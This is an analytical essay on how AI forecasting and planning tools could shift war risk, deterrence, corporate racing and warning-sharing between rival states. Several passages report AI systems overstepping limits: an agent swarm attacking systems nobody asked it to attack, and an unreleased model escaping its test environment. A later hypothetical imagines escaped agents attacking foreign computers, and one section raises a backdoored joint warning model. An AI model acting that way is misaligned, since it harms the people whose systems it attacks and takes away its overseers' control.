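Speed could matter as much as cost. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade. The United States began building its new class of missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish the first in 2031. If AI greatly accelerated military science, a rival could find a way to defeat such forces before their owner could adapt them.

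AI also helps the side that is hiding, as Geist's idea of fog-of-war machines suggests. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) advises the US military to use more deception. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report suggests that AI could also time real troop movements to coincide with gaps in satellite coverage. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that a state could add signs of fakery to its genuine signals, so that its rival never learns what a real one looks like.

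Two states with large and varied arsenals will probably go on deterring each other, unless one gains a lead too fast for the other to answer. Fear of such a lead may do harm before either state has one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about AI progress, as well as the progress itself, affect the nuclear risks that countries accept. A government that fears losing its weapons may order a launch at the first sign of attack or let junior officers launch them, which protects its ability to retaliate but makes an accidental war more likely. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute, argues that the winner of the race to build advanced AI will not rule the world if deterrence survives, and that everyone will be in danger, whoever wins, if AI undermines it.

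### When one side has better tools

Small nuclear powers have less room for error. If a state has 20 weapons instead of 200, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each one has an 82% chance of destroying them all. The small state can build more weapons or hide them better, but its rival may see the build-up as a reason to attack early.

States without nuclear weapons face a different kind of gap. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider rivals whose AI systems can plan to different depths. Some moves look attractive at first and turn out badly only several decisions later. If one side can reliably plan eight decisions ahead and the other only five, the first can set a trap that closes at the seventh. A little more computing power could then make a sudden difference by letting one side plan past the depth at which such traps work.

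Planning many steps ahead works better in chess than in war, where each step depends on uncertain facts. If a planner is right about each step 90% of the time, it gets every step of a seven-step plan right only 48% of the time. A weak state can also make long plans against it less reliable by behaving less predictably. The stronger state may still have a large advantage in areas with fewer unknowns, such as supply.

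Cheap tools would narrow some of these gaps. The best general AI models are only months behind specialised forecasters, so a small government may soon be able to buy excellent forecasts on public questions. But it will not get the satellite images and intercepted messages that a great power feeds into its own system, and for a secret attack those may matter more than forecasting skill.

Cheaper access also helps new aggressors. Shevlane and Dafoe expect that publishing dangerous research will most help people who can use it but could not have discovered it themselves. For forecasting, this group includes small defenders that never had a large planning staff, and middling powers with enough troops to attack a neighbour but too little expertise to judge their chances. A great power gains less because it could already pay for good analysis, and a government that cannot act on advice also gains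 little.

### Warning, timing, targeting and negotiation

In the OpenAI paper, Pruet and colleagues do not say whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. They interviewed senior national security officials and experts, none of whom felt confident about predicting the future. OpenAI sells AI systems and benefits if governments treat them as vital, but the paper is frank about the dangers. Pruet and colleagues note that a state that understands its rivals poorly may attack out of fear or be taken by surprise, while a better understanding can "encourage adventurism" by making victory seem assured. They also think AI might one day infer, without any spy or leak, what a cabinet said in private. Such an inference could reassure a nervous rival or show an aggressor that a government would not fight, so its effect depends on what the state that obtains it wants to do.

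Forecasting most clearly favours defenders when it warns them of an attack, since the attacker already knows whether it will attack. However, the attacker can forecast what would alert its victim and avoid doing it.

Being able to choose the timing, however, tends to favor the attacker. A defender can use the same forecast to find the weeks when it will be weak and prepare for them, as with the missile repairs, but it can't change the weather or an ally's election. An attacker can wait for a week when several such weaknesses coincide.

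Whether targeting tools help the attacker or the defender more depends on which side has to move. An invading army must leave cover and travel along roads or across water, so tools that find targets may help the defender more once an invasion is under way. In the first hour of a surprise attack, the defender's aircraft are on known bases, so the same tools help the attacker.

Negotiation is harder to classify because the same forecast can help both sides settle or help the stronger side demand more, as in Fearon's model. Pruet and colleagues say AI might make better diplomacy possible, but spend much more of their paper on threats.

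These uses are hard to separate in practice because a general AI system can serve all of them. A government that buys a system to watch for attacks can also use it to predict when a neighbour will be least prepared for one.

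## What changes when the actor is a company or a small group?

Companies and small groups, as well as governments, will use AI forecasting and planning tools. Only a few governments could start a large war, but many more companies, laboratories and small groups could harm people far away, and each can act without asking the others. Many of them can also lose no more than they own, however much damage they do.

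### When the most optimistic actor decides

Suppose twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many actors can take a step that affects everyone, the actor with the highest opinion of the step decides whether it happens. All of them may mean well and be right on average, but the highest of many estimates of the step's value will usually be too high. In 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, brought some because he thought a few could do little harm, and their descendants stripped large areas of farmland.

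Suppose that releasing a new technology would be worth −1 to the world. Each actor estimates that value with a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which happens 16% of the time. If five actors make independent estimates, all five hold back 0.84⁵, or 42%, of the time, so at least one goes ahead 58% of the time.

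A forecasting tool that halves the error cuts that 58% to 11%. If all five instead rely on one tool that is no more accurate than their own estimates, they share its error, and the figure falls to 16%.

| Estimates | One actor | Five actors | Twenty actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, error of 1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| Independent, error of 0.5 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| One shared tool, error of 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |

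Cheap tools could cancel some of this benefit by enabling more actors to go ahead. If the error is halved, about 38 independent actors are as likely to produce a mistake as five were before. If the actors share a tool, they all go ahead together when it is wrong.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors share what they know, take a vote, or allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic. If the five actors with an error of 1 voted, at least three would have to be wrong for a bad proposal to pass, which would happen only 3% of the time. Allowing for optimism takes more self-restraint. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* calculates that, with 15 actors who each judge correctly 75% of the time, an actor who thinks the step is a good idea should take it only about 15% of the time.

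Too much deference can also do harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history doesn't support the case against acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them would probably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks have brought about much progress, but they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures.

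Institutions already guard against many such mistakes. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher who can safely pass on a promising drug with possible side effects, because years of testing will follow. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups.

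None of this helps against an actor who wants the harm. Suppose an attack is worth −1 to the world but +1 to the group planning it. With an error of 1, the group wrongly concludes 16% of the time that the attack isn't worth it. A better forecasting tool that halves the error cuts that to 2%, so the attack becomes more likely. The group also has no reason to respect a vote. A company that profits from a harmful product has a similar but weaker motive. If the product is worth −1 to the world and +0.5 to the company, the same improvement in forecasting raises the chance of a launch from 69% to 84%.

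### Long-Term Capital Management

Financial firms have long bet money on probability models, and their losses are easier to measure than governments' losses. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. Its models forecast that gaps between the prices of similar bonds would narrow. The profit on each gap was tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile.

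*Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management* puts the fund's own money at about $4.8 billion at the start of 1998. Its assets were worth more than 25 times that amount. At 25 to 1, a 4% fall in the value of the assets wipes out the owners' entire stake.

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on some of its debt, and investors around the world rushed to buy the safest bonds. The gaps widened in many markets at once. LTCM's partners expected to gain or lose tens of millions of dollars on an ordinary day, but on 21 August the fund lost about $550 million. By late September it had lost more than $4 billion. The Federal Reserve, fearing wider damage, organised a rescue in which 14 financial firms put in about $3.6 billion.

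The models were partly to blame because they relied too much on data from calmer years, when trades in different markets seldom lost money together. They also didn't account enough for other firms that had copied LTCM's trades and would try to sell at the same time. But many of the price gaps the fund had bet on did narrow later, and the rescuers got their money back with a small profit. If the fund had held assets worth only five times its own money, a 4% fall in their value would have lost it a fifth of that money, and it could have waited for the gaps to narrow.

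Official inquiries focused on the fund's borrowing. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) identified excessive leverage (too much borrowing relative to a firm's own money) as the main policy issue. *Long-Term Capital Management*, a report by auditors working for Congress, found that poor credit checks by banks and brokers had let the fund grow so large. The partners had much of their own wealth in the fund, so they weren't simply gambling with other people's money. Their confidence in the models probably encouraged them to borrow more, a form of risk compensation.

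### Banks and value-at-risk

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks measured their trading risk by value-at-risk, a loss they expected to exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is $50 million, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100, or two or three times a year. The figure does not show whether the loss on such a day would be $51 million or $5 billion. Regulators let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses, so a bank with a lower value-at-risk needed less capital and could borrow more.

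The Swiss bank UBS had assets worth more than 40 times its shareholders' money at the end of 2006. It bought tens of billions of dollars of securities backed by American mortgages, many of them subprime (made to people with poor credit). On some of these securities, UBS insured itself against only the first 2% to 4% of losses. Its risk managers judged from past prices that this was enough and treated the rest as almost safe, but those prices came mostly from years when American house prices were rising.

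House prices then fell across the United States. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission (2008), Switzerland's bank regulator at the time, says the trouble spread from subprime mortgages to the rest of the housing market, and to securities backed by car loans, credit cards and student loans. AP's *UBS will write down $19 billion* (2008) put UBS's write-downs at $37.4 billion in nine months, the most any bank had reported until then.

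UBS's own review concluded that its investment bank had relied on value-at-risk, which proved "inappropriate", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. It also found that senior managers had failed to demand risk assessments from the teams buying subprime securities. In *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008*, the bank said it had also put too much emphasis on growth, and faulted the way it paid its staff.

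Goldman Sachs used value-at-risk too. When its mortgage traders lost money for about ten days in a row in late 2006, senior managers met to find out why and decided to cut the bank's exposure to mortgages. That spared Goldman much of the losses UBS suffered, so a bad model did not make them inevitable. But the model made it easier for UBS's managers to keep buying, because the risk barely appeared in their reports.

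### AI companies and the rival who might get there first

AI companies have to judge how soon a rival could build a dangerous system. Suppose a company believes that building a powerful system now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A year of safety work would cut that to 4%, but if a careless rival finishes first, the risk is 20%. If r is the chance that the rival finishes first, waiting carries a risk of 0.04 + 0.16r, so waiting is safer only if r is below 37.5%.

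Two companies that each see a 50% chance that the other will race will both race, even if both would rather wait. Each may then take the other's speed as proof that its forecast was right. The same can happen between rival states, although a company usually responds to a rival it fears by working faster rather than by attacking it.

OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic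 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the CEOs of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

The February policy still committed Anthropic to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, in two situations. In the first, Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. In the second, Anthropic had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, could make a strong case that it had contained the risk. The first situation does not arise in a close race, and a single careless competitor rules out the second. If each of four competitors independently had an 80% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all four were careful enough would be only 41%.

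In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

Forecasts can also be a reason to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei (2026), described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet, and argued that companies should improve their models more slowly. He gave no probability, so it will be hard to judge later how good the forecast was.

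OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down at times. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. On 30 November Anthropic said it had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the field before using it in research to improve later ones. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, puts the training delay at six weeks or more.

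These steps show that a company can slow down a little by itself, but not that it would give up its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI the same day, the company's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people, but also defended competition as a way to prevent a concentration of power.

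Critics think the companies are helping to create the race they fear. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first." Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that when Anthropic races to set an example on safety, it gives others a reason to race too. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but believes a leading company can also pull its competitors towards better safety practices.

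In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. A company that forecasts its rivals' progress has a financial interest in concluding that it must keep going. UBS had a similar conflict when it measured the risk of trades that were making it money. A company's fear of its rivals may be sincere and even correct, but outsiders can't easily check, because the best evidence about unreleased models is inside the companies.

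### What planning help could change for violent groups

A small violent group has no planning staff, and often nobody who will tell its leader that an idea is foolish. AI could fill some of these gaps by answering questions, comparing broad options and pointing out weak assumptions. Anthropic's policy treats help with chemical and biological weapons as especially dangerous when it goes to people with only basic technical training, or to expert-backed teams that could cause far more damage than COVID-19.

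A plan is only one of the things such a group needs. Suppose an attack requires a sound plan, practical skill, the right materials and secrecy, and the group has a 50% chance of managing each, independently of the others. Its overall chance of success is about 6%. If AI raised the chance of a sound plan to 90%, the overall chance would rise to about 11%. That is a large increase, but the group would still fail almost nine times out of ten. If AI also taught practical skills, the overall chance would rise further.

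The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, trained scientists and years to prepare, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands, though the cult had hoped to kill far more. Many of its difficulties came from making and handling materials, where written advice cannot fully replace experience.

Secrecy and discipline also conflict, because a leader who wants followers to obey has to instruct them and check what they do, and each message or record can expose the group. Members quarrel, lose their nerve or talk to the police. If each member independently has a 5% chance of exposing a plot in a year, a group of ten has a 40% chance of exposure and a group of four has 19%. AI could therefore make a group harder to catch by doing work that once required more people. But if the group uses a commercial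 AI service, the provider could notice and report it.

Threats of retaliation restrain such groups less than they restrain governments, because a group may have no territory to lose and its members may be willing to die. An accurate forecast might discourage some of them. In 2006, the political scientist Max Abrahms found that the 28 terrorist groups he studied had achieved only about 7% of their stated policy aims. A group that cares about those aims might turn to politics if it believed that figure, but one that wants revenge or mass death would have little reason to.

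## Can rivals share warnings and threat assessments?

Two governments that fear each other can compare what their warning systems show, unlike a violent group that hides from everyone. Both gain from quickly clearing up a false alarm that could start a nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI.

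### Four levels of sharing

Suppose a rocket rises from the sea near Russia. A hotline lets Moscow ask Washington what it is. Under a notification agreement, Moscow already knows that a test is due. If the two countries pool sensor data, Russian officers can see the American track of the rocket beside their own. If they make joint judgments, officers from both countries study the tracks together and send both capitals the same assessment.

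| Level | What the receiver has to trust | How far Washington and Moscow got |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | The other side's word, in a crisis | In use since 1963 |
| Notification of launches and exercises | The other side's word, given in advance | Routine since 1988 |
| Pooled sensor data | The other side's instruments, and whoever edits their output | About two weeks around New Year 2000, with American data only |
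| Joint judgment | The people or software that interpret the data | Agreed for missile launches in 2000, never begun |

### A line that staff test every two hours

In 1983 a working group started by US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres in Washington and Moscow that would watch around the clock for anything that could lead to a nuclear incident and host discussions of each side's nuclear doctrine. The agreement of September 1987 was narrower, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023). It set up a secure link between the US State Department and the Soviet Defence Ministry, mainly to carry notices required by other treaties. According to CIA reports from the talks, the Soviet side insisted on limiting the centres to nuclear matters.

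A 1988 agreement requires each country to give at least 24 hours' notice of any long-range missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area (Russian Life, 2009). Another agreement (text published by the U.S. Department of Defense) requires 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year.

The centres can also carry unplanned messages. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, a heightened state of alert, while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". This was an easy test, because relations were good and Russia could see on television why the Americans were on alert. Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START arms treaty for the United States, and Zhukov believe the centres reduce the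 risk of accidental war, but they concede there is little public evidence to prove it.

The link also survived a much worse period. In 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States sent 1,182 notices under New START and received 891. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, but both countries kept testing the line and promised to continue announcing missile launches in advance. The centres could do nothing about Russia's nuclear threats, which were deliberate, not misunderstandings that a message could clear up.

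### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a Trident, a nuclear missile carried by American submarines. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but the radar crew was never told.

Accounts of the danger differ widely. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) reported that President Yeltsin came within eight minutes of launching a counterattack. The day after the alarm, Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to his commanders, for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares Western and Russian accounts and quotes Pavel Podvig, a leading expert on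 Russia's nuclear forces, who thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day. Podvig finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later, and he rates the danger at 3 out of 10. He says Russia's standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on its soil before retaliating.

Yeltsin had a motive to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya had made Russia look weak, and within two days a Russian newspaper suggested that he wanted to remind the West of his nuclear briefcase. According to many accounts, officers saw within minutes that the rocket was no threat, so the incident probably came nowhere near starting a war.

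The incident still shows how notification can fail. Norway had told Russia's Foreign Ministry, but the notice didn't reach the military's radar crews. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it would have reached them through Russia's risk reduction centre, which is in the Defence Ministry. That seems likely, but one Russian account says the notice gave a place but no time, because the launch depended on the weather. If so, an officer who had read the notice would still have had to decide whether the rocket on the radar was the one it described.

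### A joint watch for the year 2000

Many older computers stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared that some would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. A faulty satellite or radar might then falsely report an attack. On 30 December 1999 Russian and American officers began a joint watch at the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability, on an air force base in Colorado. The Washington Times (1999) quotes the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, as saying that Pentagon officials did not really worry about false reports. They also saw the centre as a trial for a permanent one in Moscow.

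Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators. They watched data from American satellites and radars, and had a secure telephone line to Moscow. For any launch they could share only seven facts: when the missile took off, from where and in which direction, when and where it would land, what type of booster it had, and whether it was launched alone. Before midnight on New Year's Eve, they had detected three Russian Scud missiles fired at Chechnya, although the Scuds' range was below the centre's 500-kilometre threshold.

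No false missile warning occurred at the new year, so nobody learned how the crews would have handled one. Russia supplied no electronic data, though it could pass on information by telephone. If a Russian radar had indicated an American attack, the Russian officers in Colorado would have had to check that warning against data from the United States, the suspected attacker. They saw the same screens as the Americans, which made it harder for the Americans to lie to them, but they could not see what happened to the data before it reached the screens.

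### The centre that never opened

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced the plan for a permanent exchange in September 1998, according to FAS, an American arms-control group. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) gives the terms, which the two countries signed in Moscow on 4 June 2000. The Joint Data Exchange Center would have an American head and a Russian head with equal rights, and six crews, each with two Americans and two Russians. Both countries would report the launches they detected, in near real time if possible, starting with their own long-range missiles and space rockets and later adding some launches by other countries. The reports would give processed results without naming the sensor.

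The centre would have pooled data and resolved ambiguous warnings, but the memorandum left a joint commission to decide how to resolve them. It also put off a decision on taxes and barred construction until the two countries had agreed who would be liable for damage.

Fox News reported that, three years into the Joint Data Exchange Center project, a Pentagon official said taxes on American equipment and liability for the construction were holding it up, but still thought the centre could open for testing at the end of 2002. Lawyers were still negotiating liability in June 2008. The U.S. State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), a leaked cable, records that the Russians asked what could go wrong, and the Americans suggested a drunken visitor destroying computers or an accident in the car park. By the end of the day, the Russian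 lawyers had provisionally agreed that the governments would not sue each other, but they wanted American contractors to rely on insurance and be subject to Russian law.

Russia and Georgia went to war six weeks later, which badly damaged Russia's relations with Washington. The centre had still not opened when the memorandum's ten-year term ended in 2010.

Liability was probably a real obstacle. The American draft borrowed its wording from a 2006 agreement on disposing of plutonium, another joint programme that had needed to settle the same problem. But governments that badly wanted the centre probably wouldn't have let liability delay it for eight years. Distrust had slowed the project from the start. The Los Angeles Times reports that talks on what data to share broke down in spring 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, and that some analysts thought Russia wanted to hide how far its warning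 system had decayed.

### Why a shared warning can mislead

Every shared warning reveals something about its source. Even if a country does not name the sensor, reporting a launch within seconds shows that it can monitor the launch site, and missing one exposes a gap in its coverage. A forecast can reveal more, because a prediction that a rival's ally will stay out of a war may show that someone in the ally's cabinet is leaking information.

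A rival can also lie. Suppose that a large movement of bombers in a tense month has a 5% chance of being an attack and is otherwise an exercise, and that the rival gives notice of 95% of its exercises. The value of a notice then depends on whether an attacker would send a false one.

| Chance that an attacker sends a false notice | Chance of attack after a notice | Chance of attack without a notice |
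|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 49% |
| 50% | 3% | 34% |
| 100% | 5% | 0% |

A notice gives no reassurance if an attacker would always send a false one. Years of honest notices can't show which row applies, because a rival may save its lie for the day it attacks, just as it might hold a double agent in reserve.

Sharing warnings can cause trouble even when both sides are honest. Podvig (2006) argues in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that sharing could make an accidental nuclear launch more likely. If one country detects an attack and the other reports that it sees none, the second report should be reassuring, but in a crisis it may look like concealment. He also thinks Russian officers had learned to distrust their worn-out warning system, and that repairing it could raise their confidence more than its accuracy. Schelling, by contrast, had suggested that a rich state might gain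 by paying to improve its rival's warning system.

Podvig would prefer each country to keep its missiles unable to launch at short notice, without revealing when they are in that state. A false alarm then couldn't lead to an immediate launch, and a rival would never know when it was safe to attack. This would protect against error more reliably than a data link, but armed forces have resisted giving up the ability to respond quickly. Podvig's examples of confusion are hypothetical, but two weeks without incident in Colorado are not enough evidence to refute them.

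### How to make lying harder

If both countries owned the sensors, each could inspect them and receive their raw data directly. That would leave less room for editing than the processed reports planned for Moscow. But both countries would also learn the sensors' blind spots, and the country hosting a sensor could cut its power.

Officers from both countries can question each other and telephone home, but they can vouch only for what they see. If a Russian officer in Colorado had reported that the screens showed no launch, Moscow would still have had to trust that the data were genuine and that he was speaking freely.

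Staff who test a line every two hours will notice when it stops working, and if attackers seldom lie, a missing notice is a serious warning. However, Podvig estimates that a missile from an American submarine near Russia could hit Moscow in about 15 minutes, so an attack could be over before the next test. Governments also stop sending notices for political reasons. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine's defence. Anyone who took the missing notices as preparation for a nuclear attack would have been wrong.

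### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have much less practice at this. Their leaders discussed AI at a summit in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the two countries' first on AI under the Trump administration.

After President Xi's visit to Washington that September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the written statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China also said in its statement that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

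Most of what is known about the channel's purpose comes from officials' remarks. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

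Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is one official's spoken account, whereas both governments had published the September commitments. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

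An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's swarm attacked other systems, Beijing might mistake this for a US government operation. Washington could send a message like the one of 11 September 2001, but it could send the same message if it had ordered the attack. Beijing would have more reason to believe a warning that arrived before it had noticed anything and explained how to stop the agents, because a real attacker would not want to give that help.

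Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency happens. Gottemoeller and Zhukov had earlier suggested how the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France could do this for nuclear weapons. The five countries would start with briefings on how existing notices work, then notify each other of missile launches, and finally share a network with a special message for emergencies. Gottemoeller and Zhukov expect China to need convincing, because its officials are not used to routine messages without constant supervision from above. But China already has a launch notification agreement with Russia.

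An AI version of missile launch notifications would need something equally regular to report. A missile launch has a date and a place, but the United States and China would first have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. Reporting minor incidents could give the staff practice, though each report would also reveal something about the reporting country's models to a competitor.

### Could both sides rely on one AI model?

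Two rivals could go further and have one AI model assess warnings for both. Each government would run an identical copy on its own computers, give it the same data and compare the answers. If both set their copies to always give the same answer to the same data, a difference would suggest that someone had changed the model or the data.

The assessment could be wrong even if both governments get the same answer. Either government could falsify the data or hold some back. Whoever trained the model might have taught it to overlook a particular pattern, and nobody can yet inspect a large model well enough to rule that out. An attacker could also test its plans on its own copy of the model, as it could with any warning system sold to many governments.

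Each government would also keep its best intelligence out of the joint model, so its national system would use information that the joint model lacked. Suppose the joint model puts the chance of an attack at 5% and one country's own system puts it at 25%. In the earlier example of reciprocal fear, a state did better by striking first once the chance of an attack passed 20%. The government would probably believe its own system, while its rival might wrongly assume that both had accepted the 5% estimate.

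If both governments did trust the joint model, its errors could be more dangerous. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Chatham House, a British research institute, recounts that this rating made the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspicious. He also doubted that a real first strike would use so few missiles, and he reported a false alarm. Sunlight had triggered the sensors. If officers in two capitals got the same wrong answer from one model, each might take the other's agreement as confirmation.

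A joint model could begin with the narrower job of identifying rockets. Hundreds of space launches take place each year, and each rocket's identity usually becomes clear soon afterwards, so both governments could measure how often the model was wrong while keeping their own warning systems. Such a model might have helped the Russian radar crew in 1995, but a good record on research rockets would be weak evidence of how it would handle a rival trying to fool it.

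## What would turn these tools toward preventing catastrophe?

A joint warning centre can help two governments that both want peace clear up a false alarm, but it cannot stop a government that has decided to attack. Any measure for making AI forecasting safer therefore has to help people avoid disaster more than it helps them plan an attack, and it has to work even when someone wants to attack.

A measure can help without keeping the tools from aggressors entirely. In the earlier example of 48 cautious governments and two aggressive ones, the cautious governments blunder into about ten wars a century and the aggressive ones start four. A tool that halves the cautious governments' risk prevents about five wars. It does more good than harm as long as it multiplies the aggressive governments' risk by less than 2.2. Nobody knows the real figures, but limiting how much aggressors gain from a tool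 could be enough to make it prevent more wars than it causes.

### Building the protective tools first

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues for speeding up the uses of AI that most reduce the risk of catastrophe. These include forecasting, negotiating agreements and checking that countries keep them. Companies will build the profitable tools anyway, so extra effort might bring those forward by only weeks or months, but even that could change which tool arrives first. For example, if AI that can find hidden missile launchers were 12 months away and AI that can verify a treaty protecting them were 15 months away, speeding up the treaty tool by four months would make it arrive first.

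Supporters could turn these tools toward preventing catastrophe by collecting training data, designing tests, persuading companies to set aside computing power, or making the tools easier to use. They could start on their own, whereas delaying a dangerous use usually takes wide agreement. Negotiation may be the most promising use for preventing war. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* suggests that AI could rapidly simulate thousands of hours of negotiation to find deals that people would miss.

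Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three tools in more detail. One would answer everyday questions about the future with forecasts as good as a superforecaster's. Another would simulate a plan hundreds of times in ordinary language, and the third would use public information to work out what powerful people are doing and why. The simulator could also look for points where a small change would greatly affect the outcome. This could help a general choose which bridge to destroy to win a war, as well as help a diplomat find a concession that prevents one.

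Forethought worries that these tools could help people scheme, that users could trust them too much, and that whoever can afford the most computing power could outmanoeuvre everyone else. Its *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds that a misleading tool could win people's trust early and then be hard to displace. Its *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* warns that confidential coordination tools could help people plot coups. Forethought still expects the benefits to outweigh these risks, but describes this as a judgement call that it should revisit.

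That judgement is hard to defend for general forecasting tools, which companies are already building and which help attackers as well as defenders. It is easier to defend for treaty inspection, because an AI inspector that reports only whether a site complies would reveal little that an attacker could use. A government planning an attack could refuse inspection, but refusing would give its neighbours a reason to prepare.

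### Who gets the tools

Developers could release forecasting tools to everyone, to allies only, or only to countries that need to defend themselves. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) favours wide release, arguing that if the tools become very powerful, AI companies, governments and opposition parties may need them at about the same time to check one another. Wide release would also give the tools to aggressors, including those that could not have built their own.

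Giving the tools only to allies would make rivals fear falling behind, and an ally can also start a war. Limiting them to countries that are defending themselves is just as hard, because a government's aims can change. In the 1980s the United States gave Iraq satellite intelligence to help it hold off Iran, and Iraq invaded Kuwait two years after that war ended.

A safer option is to share a tool's warnings without sharing the tool itself. A government that learns troops are gathering on its border can prepare, but it can't easily turn that warning into a plan to invade someone else. The United States shared warnings with Ukraine before the 2022 invasion. The drawback is that the threatened country depends on a foreign government to tell it the truth in time.

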